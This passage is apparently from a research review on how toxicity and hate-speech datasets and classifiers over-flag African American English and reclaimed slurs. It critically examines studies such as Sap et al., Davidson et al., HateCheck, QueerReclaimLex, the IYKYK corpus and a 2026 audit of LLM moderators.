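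Suppose white-aligned tweets mostly enter a keyword-sampled corpus through "yankees" and AAE-aligned tweets mostly through "bitch". Annotators who judge every tweet by the same standard will label far more of the AAE-aligned tweets offensive. The correlation between AAE and offensive labels will be high even if both groups swear equally often on Twitter as a whole. The Founta corpus is less exposed to this problem because it began with random tweets, but its makers then added tweets that had negative sentiment and contained Hatebase terms.

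### What the trained classifiers add

Sap and colleagues next trained a classifier on each corpus and tested it on held-out tweets. The Davidson classifier wrongly labeled 46.3% of non-offensive AAE-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of white-aligned ones. The Founta classifier's false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively.

These figures show that the classifiers exaggerate a pattern in the labels. Because "non-offensive" here means that annotators had labeled the tweet non-offensive, the figures can't measure the annotators' mistakes, though people often quote them as if they did.

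The AAE-aligned tweets in the Davidson corpus were also mostly labeled offensive. The corpus's classifier was 94.3% accurate on AAE-aligned tweets and 87.5% accurate on white-aligned ones, but its false positive rate on AAE-aligned tweets was 46.3%. Accuracy could be that high with so many false positives only if annotators had labeled at least 87% of those AAE-aligned tweets offensive, which left the classifier few examples of acceptable AAE to learn from.

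The researchers then ran the classifiers on two large sets of ordinary tweets. In a set of 56 million, the Davidson classifier gave AAE-aligned tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The often-repeated claim that AAE is "up to two times" more likely to be labeled offensive comes from this result, so it refers to labels assigned by a classifier.

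The other set came from survey participants who had stated their own race, 3,184 of them white and 374 African American. The averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. This comparison doesn't use the dialect model at all, so a flaw in that model can't explain the gap. The gap is smaller, as one would expect given that many African Americans don't tweet in AAE. (The correlation between inferred AAE and self-reported race was only 0.21.)

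Nobody read these tweets to see which were harmful. Sap and colleagues assume, in a footnote, that the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another. They say that testing this would require a deep understanding of the norms around profane and toxic speech. Without that assumption, a higher rate of flags could reflect more false positives, more harmful tweets or both.

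### Comparing tweets that share a word

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, extended the comparison to five corpora. Besides the Davidson and Founta corpora, they used corpora by Waseem and Hovy, Waseem alone, and Golbeck and others, all built from keyword searches. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each corpus, then drew repeated samples from 1.1 million tweets by users whose wording was consistently AAE-aligned and 14.5 million by users whose wording was consistently white-aligned.

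They repeated the test using only tweets that contained the n-word with a final "-a". The table shows the share of tweets each classifier flagged.

| Corpus and label | All tweets: AAE-aligned | All tweets: white-aligned | With the n-word: AAE-aligned | With the n-word: white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 14.7% | 10.0% |
| Waseem, sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
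| Davidson, hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 57.8% | 64.5% |
| Davidson, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 41.8% | 34.7% |
| Golbeck, harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 8.5% | 7.8% |
| Founta, hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Founta, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 8.6% | 6.7% |

Among all tweets, the AAE-aligned ones were flagged more often in every comparison except for the racism label in the Waseem and Hovy corpus, which that classifier hardly ever used. The five corpora are not equally good tests, though. According to Sap and colleagues, two users wrote 70% of the sexist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy corpus.

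Waseem's annotators were feminist and anti-racism activists, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that they may have been as biased as everyone else. That is possible, but the activists labeled tweets from the same keyword search that Waseem and Hovy had used, so the two corpora may share a sampling problem rather than annotator bias.

When all the tweets contain the n-word, most of the gaps shrink, and the gap for "hate" reverses in both the Davidson and Founta corpora. The Davidson classifier labeled nearly every such tweet from either group "hate" or "offensive", and the Founta classifier labeled nearly every one "hate" or "abusive". Dialect affected only which of the two labels a tweet received.

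The results for "bitch" were less consistent. The Founta classifier labeled 7.4% of AAE-aligned tweets containing that word hateful, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones, while the Davidson classifier labeled about 99% of both groups offensive.

The n-word and "bitch" are too rare to explain the whole gap in flagging rates. The n-word appeared in 2.25% of AAE-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. Flagging every tweet with either word would produce a gap of at most 3.3 percentage points, but the Davidson classifier's gap, for "hate" and "offensive" together, was 13.8 points. Other wording, perhaps more swearing or harmless features of AAE, must account for the rest. Davidson and colleagues did not examine which words their classifiers relied on. They acknowledge that real differences in abuse between the two sets of tweets could explain the results,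 and that the dialect model may use some of the same words to infer race.

A better argument that the classifiers over-flag AAE doesn't assume equal toxicity. Founta's team estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. The classifier trained on their corpus labeled 17.8% of AAE-aligned tweets abusive. Most of those flags are wrong unless the true rate among AAE-aligned tweets is at least about three times the top of that range. By the same reasoning, most of the flags on white-aligned tweets are wrong too. But the corpus contains far more abuse than Twitter does, and training on it could produce excess flags even if every label were correct.

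### Swearing or grammar?

If the labels are biased against AAE itself and not just against swearing, models trained on them should also penalise its grammar. Harris and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on the Davidson and Founta corpora and ran it on 50,000 AAE-aligned tweets. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass".

The share classified as offensive fell from 96% to 64%, and the share classified as abusive from 68% to 51%. The share that the Founta version classified as "hate" fell from 28% to 5%. Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023), in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated this part of the study and confirmed the direction of the effect, but found its size depended heavily on the list of replacement words.

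Grammar seemed to make almost no difference to how often tweets were classified as offensive. Harris and colleagues searched for phrases from four categories of AAE grammar, such as "he be" and "ain't nobody". The Davidson version classified between 25% and 29% of the tweets in each category as offensive, compared with 28% of all AAE-aligned tweets.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Harris and colleagues compare AAE-aligned tweets that contain a listed phrase with AAE-aligned tweets in general, so a penalty that applied to all AAE-aligned tweets would not show up. The lists also include "wanna" and "gonna", which are common in all kinds of casual English. They themselves call for a direct comparison with standard English equivalents.

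Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tried to separate the effect of AAE vocabulary on toxicity scores from that of swearing. They counted expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech with more than 1,800 entries, then used regression to predict the scores while controlling for swearing, parts of speech and other features. On 500 tweets, more AAE expressions were associated with higher scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity tool. The coefficient was 0.22, compared with 0.86 for swearing, with both counts rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Another tool, Detoxify, gave a similar result. Its "unbiased" version showed no significant effect on tweets, but it did show one on YouTube film reviews and recorded interviews.

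They also looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings but very different scores. In the interviews, the sentence with the worse score had more AAE expressions in 187 of 243 pairs and fewer in 30. The split was much closer in the film reviews, where the sentence with the worse score had more in 272 of 568 pairs and fewer in 209.

The word list matched about one expression per sentence both in interviews with African American speakers and in interviews with white speakers from Ohio. It therefore does not measure AAE very well, which makes the regression coefficients hard to interpret.

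Matched texts avoid this difficulty. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) uses 20 messages, each written in both standard English and AAE. The two versions differ in features such as verb forms and negation but have the same content. Törnberg had 19 language models label them, a task that researchers and companies increasingly give to models instead of human annotators. Eighteen of the models labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, by an average of 9 percentage points. All 19 were more likely to label them angry.

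Grammar and spelling can raise a toxicity label even when the content stays the same, at least when the annotator is a language model. This result comes from only twenty constructed pairs, and human annotators may react differently. The effect on toxicity was also much smaller than on how professional the writing seemed, where the average gap was 77 points.

Sabadin and colleagues cite the HateCheck tests, in which four models almost always recognized harmless profanity as harmless but classified most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful. A model can learn that "a great fucking idea" is harmless if its training data contain enough friendly swearing. Friendly uses of a word are more likely to be missing from that data when mainly one community uses the word that way.

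### Telling annotators about the speaker

The most direct evidence about the labels comes from an experiment that Sap and colleagues also ran on human annotators. They took 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta corpora and collected five new judgments of each under three conditions. One group of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's inferred dialect, and a third also saw the author's likely race. Workers answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

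| Mean score for AAE-aligned tweets | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Offensive to the worker | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Every decrease is statistically significant except the one from 0.33 to 0.30. The share of plain "yes" answers to the question about anyone fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when workers saw the dialect, and to 30.1% when they saw the likely race.

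Some of the fall may come from workers following instructions, although the usual interpretation is that the extra information corrected their misreading of AAE. The instructions stated that the n-word with a final "-a" and the suffix "-ass" "are considered harmless" in AAE or when Black people use them. The race condition also included worked examples, one of which used the n-word and had "no" as the answer to whether it was toxic.

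Politeness could also explain some of the workers' leniency. About three quarters of them were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that people who want to avoid seeming prejudiced may change their answers. The reported averages also combine AAE-aligned tweets from every toxicity category, so they can't show whether workers became more lenient only towards harmless tweets or towards abusive ones too.

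Garg and colleagues warn that information about a speaker can trigger an annotator's prejudice instead of correcting it. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) found a similar effect in language models. In *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements*, the four open models they tested were far more likely to call the same utterance "very offensive" when the prompt attributed it to a Black person. However, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* found that GPT-4o took the author's race into account when judging reclaimed slurs, much as human annotators did.

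The wording of the question affected scores more than information about the speaker did. Workers who saw only the tweet gave average scores of 0.55 when asked whether it could offend anyone and 0.33 when asked whether it offended them, a difference twice as large as the effect of naming the dialect. A dataset maker who asks the first question will collect many more positive labels than one who asks the second, and neither question measures whether the post did any harm.

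The same ambiguity affects the Davidson corpus. Harris and colleagues describe its "offensive" category as covering any text with profanity, harmful or not. Under that definition, "I saw his ass yesterday" is correctly labeled offensive, and the mistake is to treat the label as a record of harm, much as the hospital software treated cost as a record of illness. But the crowdworkers were told to judge the whole tweet in context and not to decide based on particular words, which would make the label itself wrong.

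Either way, "offensive" and "abusive" labels very probably overstate the harm in AAE. Speakers mean no hostility by some of the words that attract these labels, and annotators gave lower ratings when they learned who was probably speaking. Sabadin and colleagues also cite a later study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic, which politeness can't explain. The size of the error is unknown. Measuring it would take a sample of tweets with reliable information about both dialect and harm. Davidson and colleagues and Harris and colleagues both call for such data.

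The evidence of inflation is much weaker for hate speech labels. In the Davidson corpus, these labels are not associated with AAE, and in the Founta corpus, the association depends almost entirely on one reclaimed slur.

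## How are reclaimed slurs labelled, and who can say which uses are harmless?

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) borrow the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between two ways that members of a group reclaim a slur used against them. In pride reclamation, they present the word to everyone as an acceptable name for their group, as many now do with "queer". In insular reclamation, of which the n-word is the usual example, they use the word among themselves as a sign of camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable as a name for the group.

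In insular reclamation, a group reclaims a slur only for use among its own members. The word remains hostile when outsiders use it, so the same text can be a greeting or an attack. Whether a slur counts as reclaimed varies with the speaker, the observer and the word itself, according to Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*.

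Annotators usually see only the text, so they must label a sentence the same way whoever wrote it. The label most likely to be right depends on who usually writes such sentences where a company uses the labels. On a forum for drag performers, nearly every slur may come from members of the group it targets, in which case a "hateful" label would nearly always be wrong.

### Tests on older classifiers

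For *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short English test cases to find specific weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. They built the harmless cases as contrasts to hateful ones, so the set includes both friendly and hostile uses of slurs. Around the start of 2021, they tested four classifiers. Two were versions of the language model BERT, one trained on the Davidson corpus and one on the Founta corpus, and two were commercial tools, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows how often each classifier correctly labelled reclaimed slurs as non-hateful. In the table and the rest of this section, "f-word" means the anti-gay slur.

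| Reclaimed word | Test cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-word ending in "-a" | 19 | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F-word, short form | 16 | 0% | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| F-word, long form | 16 | 0% | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| "Queer" | 15 | 0% | 73.3% | 80.0% | 0% |
| "Bitch" | 15 | 100% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 100% |
| All | 81 | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |

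The classifiers seem to have learned a label for each word. The two BERT models gave nearly opposite labels to the n-word and to "queer". They have the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from their training data. The Founta result for the n-word is expected, because the word accounts for most of the link between AAE and "hateful" labels in that corpus.

The four classifiers flagged between 41% and 66% of 144 hateful uses of slurs, but between 60% and 82% of the reclaimed uses. None flagged hateful uses more often than reclaimed ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the hateful cases cover slurs against more groups, but a classifier that could recognise reclamation should flag hateful uses clearly more often.

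HateCheck doesn't measure how often people would agree about real posts, because Röttger and colleagues tested only kinds of speech for which they could write clear cases, and dropped the cases on which their annotators disagreed. Agreement was nearly perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But the paper lists none of the ten annotators as Black (seven were white, two Middle Eastern and one of mixed background). So most, and perhaps all, of the people who confirmed that the n-word cases were harmless were not Black.

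*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) builds on linguistic research into "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that some LGBTQ people trade to cope with hostility. A tool that scores each insult as toxic does not account for its purpose. According to Dorn and colleagues' summary, the study found that Perspective ranked tweets by contestants on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists.

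The ranking doesn't provide an error rate for either group. White nationalists can express contempt in polite words, so the ranking could reflect missed harm in their tweets as well as over-flagging of the drag queens' tweets.

### The same text from two speakers

Dorn and colleagues tried to measure how much a slur's harm depends on who uses it. They collected tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their Twitter profiles, choosing ones that used a slur in a possibly harmless way but that the toxicity tool Detoxify rated highly toxic. To build the dataset QueerReclaimLex, they turned these tweets into 109 templates with a gap in place of the slur, then filled the gaps with eight slurs, including "queer", "dyke" and "sissy". Six transgender or non-binary annotators, two for each text, judged whether the text would be harmful if its author belonged to the group that the slur targets,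 and whether it would be harmful if the author did not.

The annotators labeled 15.5% of the texts harmful if an insider wrote them and 82.4% harmful if an outsider did. They objected to insiders' texts mostly because the writer was using the slur against somebody else. They were less likely to label an outsider's text harmful if the writer was quoting a slur, recalling an incident or objecting to someone else's use of the word.

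Some of this gap comes from the definition of harm that the annotators were given. It lists nine ways an outsider's post can be harmful, such as using a slur pejoratively or attacking a minority, and only two that apply to everybody. An annotator who followed it closely would have to excuse some posts by insiders that would count as harmful from anyone else. The definition may also help explain why annotators agreed so well, with a kappa of 0.80 for insiders and 0.60 for outsiders. The researchers also removed 88 instances that one annotator labelled "harmful" and the other "not harmful".

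They then tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models that are now several generations old (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B). With no information about the author, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the texts that were harmful if an insider wrote them, but only 18% of its flags were right, compared with 15.5% if it had flagged every text. Telling Llama 2 in the prompt that an insider had written the text made little difference, with 18% of its flags right instead of 19%. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised this to 40%.

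The language models' scores also depended too heavily on which slur was used. The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' scores, but at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores when the model had no information about the author.

Dorn and colleagues report that the models did worst on the 464 texts that clearly came from an insider, such as those in which the writer says "us". Without extra help, no more than 8% of any model's flags on these texts were right. This seems to be mostly because few of the texts were harmful, which left few correct flags to make. The published figures imply that there were only about 15 harmful texts. A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless texts in this subset, compared with about 80% of all the harmless insider texts. That is still a terrible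 error rate, but the model may have made some use of the clues.

### When members of the community disagree

QueerReclaimLex makes community annotation look like a good solution. Ask the people whom the slur targets, specify who is speaking, and they will mostly agree. The IYKYK corpus, which Chance and colleagues released in April 2026, is much less encouraging. (The name stands for "if you know, you know".)

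The corpus has 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and "bitch". About half come from Twitter, now X, and most of the rest from existing hate speech datasets. The researchers chose posts that Detoxify had rated either highly toxic or not toxic. They recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people who work on AI, and let each person choose a word that their own community had reclaimed. Twenty-one people finished the task. (The paper's section on recruitment gives nine annotators for the f-word and six for "bitch", but its table of results contains 600 answers per question for the f-word and 900 for "bitch", so those two numbers must be the wrong way round.)

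To measure agreement, they used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often annotators disagreed with how often they would have disagreed by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if all annotators agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. If annotators answer "yes" half the time, two random answers would differ on 50% of posts, and an alpha of 0.2 means that two annotators differed on 40%. Researchers usually consider 0.8 high.

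The table also shows how often annotators wanted an automated moderation system to report a post as hate speech, first if an insider had written it and then if an outsider had.

| | F-word | "Bitch" | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Alpha: kind of reclamation (pride, insular or neither) | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Alpha: is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Alpha: report it if from an insider? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
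| Alpha: report it if from an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Alpha: average of all seven questions | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Wanted it reported if from an insider | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| Wanted it reported if from an outsider | 56% | 56% | 54% |

The speaker clearly matters to these annotators, but less than in QueerReclaimLex. The annotators rarely agreed about particular posts, and for n-word posts from outsiders they agreed slightly less often than if they had answered at random.

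Annotators agreed poorly on the two questions about reporting, even though both specified the speaker's group membership. They agreed more about whether a use was derogatory, where they were told to assume nothing about the author. Knowing the author's identity would therefore probably not have resolved most of the disagreement, although other missing context, such as the rest of the conversation, might have.

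Some of the disagreement arose because annotators knew different things. One post said that "bitches" wanted "a lemonade moment". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who made an album called *Lemonade*. Another thought it was nonsense, and the two gave opposite labels for the post's context.

In interviews with seven of the annotators, Chance and colleagues also heard of differences that more context would not remove. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word and thought it belonged more to cisgender gay men. An interviewee from outside the US said that people there use "bitch" more openly to attack women. Both interviewees who had labeled the n-word thought that only insiders should say it. One of them also distinguished the "-a" ending, which Black speakers more often reclaim, from the "-er" ending, which more strongly signals malice.

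Chance and colleagues argue that such disagreement is a real feature of how communities understand these words, and that researchers should not treat it as error. The interviews support this, but the low alphas are weaker evidence than they seem. The annotators received no training and found the question about kinds of reclamation difficult, and some couldn't tell the two kinds apart. A few posts didn't use a slur at all but referred to cigarettes (in British slang) or a female dog. Annotators left 12% of the required answers for "bitch" blank. Clearer instructions and better-chosen posts would probably have raised agreement, though it is hard to guess by how much.

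The researchers also compared the annotators' answers with Perspective's "identity attack" scores. Perspective scored every n-word post at 0.40 or above. On average, its score differed by 0.42 from the share of annotators who wanted a post reported when they supposed an insider had written it, but by only 0.14 when they supposed an outsider had. Perspective therefore seems to score n-word posts as if outsiders had written all of them.

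If six annotators each had a 54% chance of saying "report" and answered at random, a tool that scored every post 0.54 would be off by about 0.17. Perspective's 0.14 is hardly better, so it isn't a sign of good judgment about outsiders.

### The 2026 audit

With Perspective closing, companies are turning to language models for moderation. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used the IYKYK posts to test eight possible replacements. Four were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama. The other four were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. Chance and Chang compared each model's verdict of "reclaimed" or "derogatory" with the majority vote of the community annotators.

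Agreement between the models and the annotators was mostly low. Across all three words, Cohen's kappa, on which chance scores 0, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of the two labels. As a group, models built for moderation did no better than general-purpose ones. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Llama Guard 3 assigned most of the posts it flagged to its "hate" category, whether or not the annotators considered them reclaimed.

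ShieldGemma judges a post against a written policy, so its users can edit the policy without retraining the model. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement in the audit. (F1 combines the share of "reclaimed" verdicts that are right with the share of reclaimed posts that the model finds.)

The amendment mostly made ShieldGemma more lenient in general. The estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the falls were 0.15 and 0.13, so the amendment did little to help the model distinguish between the two. As the researchers point out, leniency raises the F1 score because most posts in the corpus count as reclaimed. A model that flagged nothing would miss every derogatory post but still have an F1 of about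 0.74, which is higher than the amended ShieldGemma's.

Adding definitions to the prompts of the other models had mixed effects. It improved the F1 scores of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but Llama 3.1 and WildLlama got worse. When the models explained their verdicts, they repeated the vocabulary of the definitions for both labels, including the word "reclamatory" in explanations of why a post was derogatory. (The audit describes Omni-Moderation both as a tool that returns scores and as one that writes explanations, which makes its results hard to interpret.)

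### How far to trust the audit

Chance and Chang conclude that all the systems fail most on language that Black communities have reclaimed. For the n-word, only Llama 3.1 had a kappa above zero, and it was just 0.04.

Disagreement among the annotators could also explain these numbers. The audit merges pride and insular reclamation into one label, on which the annotators' alpha was 0.21 for "bitch", 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The models also did best on "bitch" and worst on the n-word. If the annotators' answers about the n-word are close to random, their majority vote is too, and even a perfect model couldn't match it reliably. We therefore can't tell from the kappas whether the models are worse at understanding the reclaimed n-word, though they may well be.

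The labels also don't quite measure whether a use is derogatory. Annotators chose between pride, insular and neither, and the audit treats "neither" as derogatory. A joke about smoking 20 cigarettes at once could therefore count as derogatory toward gay people if it uses the British slang for cigarettes. Reclaimed and derogatory uses can also overlap, since one insider can use a slur to belittle another. When asked directly, annotators called 58.5% of the uses derogatory, although the audit counts about 59% of the posts in the same corpus as reclaimed.

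The annotators were also told to suppose that the author was an insider. The models initially lacked this instruction, and the longer prompt added it along with the definitions. Some of the gains that the audit attributes to definitions may therefore come from asking the models the same question that the annotators answered.

The audit tested some models on a task they weren't built for. The Allen Institute designed WildGuard mainly to judge conversations between people and chatbots, but the audit gave it social media posts as if they were requests. Chance and Chang acknowledge this and say their results don't show that the systems fail at their intended tasks. The finding that WildGuard flags every reclaimed slur is still useful, because platforms do reuse such tools. It also doesn't depend much on the disputed labels, since the model flagged nearly everything in the corpus.

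The models also date from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2), and much stronger ones were available by 2026. GPT-4o can take an author's race into account when given it, so its weak results here may be partly due to how little information it had about the authors.

Small models trained specifically to spot reclamation have struggled too. In February 2026, 19 teams took part in MultiPRIDE, a contest to identify reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms in tweets. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) describes one entry, a lightweight classifier whose F1 score for reclaimed uses was 0.81 in Italian, 0.52 in Spanish and 0.31 in English. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), which describes another entry, notes that reclaimed examples are scarce and that people reclaim slurs differently across languages and cultures.

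Label quality may be a problem here as well. One English tweet labeled "reclaimed" is friendly but doesn't reclaim the slur. Its writer uses "tranny" only when working on cars and thinks trans people are "too fabulous" for the abbreviation.

### What community labels can settle

Community labels are good enough to reject the rule that a slur is always hateful. For each of the three words in IYKYK, annotators were usually against reporting a post by an insider (71% of answers for the f-word, 59% for "bitch" and 76% for the n-word). These are averages, so they hold even if annotators disagree about particular posts. A tool that flags every use of these words by insiders therefore over-flags by these annotators' standards. The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from six to nine people per word, all of whom the researchers found through AI networks.

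A developer can't use the same labels to determine which n-word posts are harmless. Because agreement is this close to chance, a second panel of six could easily reverse many of the first panel's majority votes. A classifier's false positive rate, measured against those votes, would then depend heavily on who was on the panel.

A developer could get more consistent labels by giving annotators a stricter definition, as Dorn and colleagues did. But their definition has a policy built into it, that most of the grounds for calling an outsider's post harmful don't apply to insiders. That may be a sensible policy, and community members might choose it themselves. Still, high agreement under such a definition is mainly evidence that annotators can apply the policy, and weaker evidence that the policy is right.

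It is also unclear who belongs to the community. Black in AI and Queer in AI can find people whom a slur targets, but the trans interviewee in the queer group saw the f-word as somebody else's word and felt like an outsider when judging it. A panel of mostly cisgender gay men might accept more uses of the word than a panel of mostly trans people.

If the target harm is the hurt that a post causes its readers, then "should a model report this?" is another proxy for it, even when a perfectly representative panel answers. The IYKYK annotators called 57% of the f-word uses derogatory but wanted only 29% reported if an insider had written them. Some of them evidently thought that a post could be derogatory without an automated moderator needing to report it. One interviewee pointed out that people have different emotional responses to the f-word, and didn't know whether removing a post to protect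 one person was worth the harm to others who use the word.

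## Whose judgement does a safety label record?

Most datasets give each post a single label, however much the annotators disagreed about it. To produce that label, a developer decides whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine their answers. Each of these decisions can change the label.

### From many opinions to one label

Many developers hire annotators through crowdwork sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose American workers are younger and whiter than the US population. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adds that these sites often don't limit how much one person may label, so a few prolific workers can dominate a dataset.

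Labels can also depend on the instructions given to the people doing the labeling. For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), Rahman, Murthy and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to label 9,667 tweets, with three workers per tweet. In the pilot rounds, workers marked many pornographic tweets as hateful. The researchers rewrote the instructions and used only the 4,999 tweets labeled afterwards in their experiments. Telling people what a label is for can also change their answers. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code banned.

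Finally, the developer combines the answers, usually by majority vote among three to five people. This works well against careless mistakes. If five annotators each have an independent 80% chance of being right, their majority is right 94% of the time.

But voting also removes minority views, including correct ones. Suppose one person in ten recognises a phrase in a post as a coded insult, and nobody else sees anything wrong with it. A random panel of five will then label the post harmful less than 1% of the time, and a larger panel even less often. Someone who sees only the final label can't tell a unanimous vote from a three-to-two vote.

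### Annotators' beliefs

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, ran two studies on how annotators' beliefs relate to their ratings. In one, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five contained swearing, with no overlap. Participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes. Their "racist beliefs" score came from the Modern Racism Scale, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment toward minorities.

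The table shows how strongly some of these traits correlated with ratings of how racist the posts were.

| Annotator's trait | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.574 | 0.089 |
| Conservative politics | −0.441 | 0.076 (narrowly missed significance) |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.528 | Not significant |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.467 | Not significant |

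The abstract presents the findings on anti-Black and AAE posts side by side, but the link with racist beliefs is much stronger for the anti-Black posts. Based on squared correlations, these beliefs account for about a third of the variation in how racist people found the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the AAE posts. They had no significant link with how offensive people found the AAE posts.

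The other study used 571 posts from existing datasets and 173 participants. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. People with higher racist-belief scores again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. For AAE posts, the link between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings narrowly missed significance, and the link with racism ratings was not significant. Conservative politics was a more consistent predictor, as conservative participants rated AAE posts as both more offensive and more racist.

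There is strong evidence that prejudice leads annotators to miss harm in anti-Black posts, but only weak evidence that it leads them to over-flag AAE. The strong correlation is partly unsurprising, because someone who denies that racial inequality exists will see little racism in a post asking why there is no white history month. It is still a serious problem for dataset makers, because the annotators most likely to miss the harm in such posts are those who agree with the posts.

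Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to rate AAE as more toxic than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference in either study. The larger study found a gap of 0.14 standard deviations, but it had only about 83 Black participants, so the true gap could be more than twice that size. The researchers note that Black people differ in their views of AAE, and that many non-Black people now use it online. They recommend recruiting people who speak or understand AAE, which is a different criterion from race.

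### Asking the people a comment is about

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, tested "specialized rater pools", whose members share an identity. The three pools, all American, were African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments from news sites. The researchers had chosen about two thirds of the comments because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people.

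On average, the pools barely differed. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.99 times those of the African American pool, and the second difference was not significant. The gaps were larger for threats, where the odds ratios were 0.82 and 0.71.

Averages can hide disagreements in opposite directions. For about 12% of comments, a specialized pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and it was higher about as often as it was lower. One comment read "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five control raters called it toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did. In another, the commenter criticized a news story for not mentioning that the killer was black and the victims were white. All five African American raters called it toxic, and none of the control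 raters did.

These examples come from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, and panels of five can differ a lot by chance. If individual ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of one point, two panels drawn from the same pool would differ by a full point on more than a tenth of comments, so the 12% figure may include a lot of noise. Still, 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned one of the identity groups, compared with about 49% of those with no gap. Either the pools do see such comments differently, or everyone finds them harder to judge.

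Goyal and colleagues also trained the same kind of model on each pool's labels. The model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels was the best of the three on HateCheck and the worst on a set of news comments. The researchers point out that whoever labels the test set in effect decides which model is best.

### Why raters disagree about chatbots

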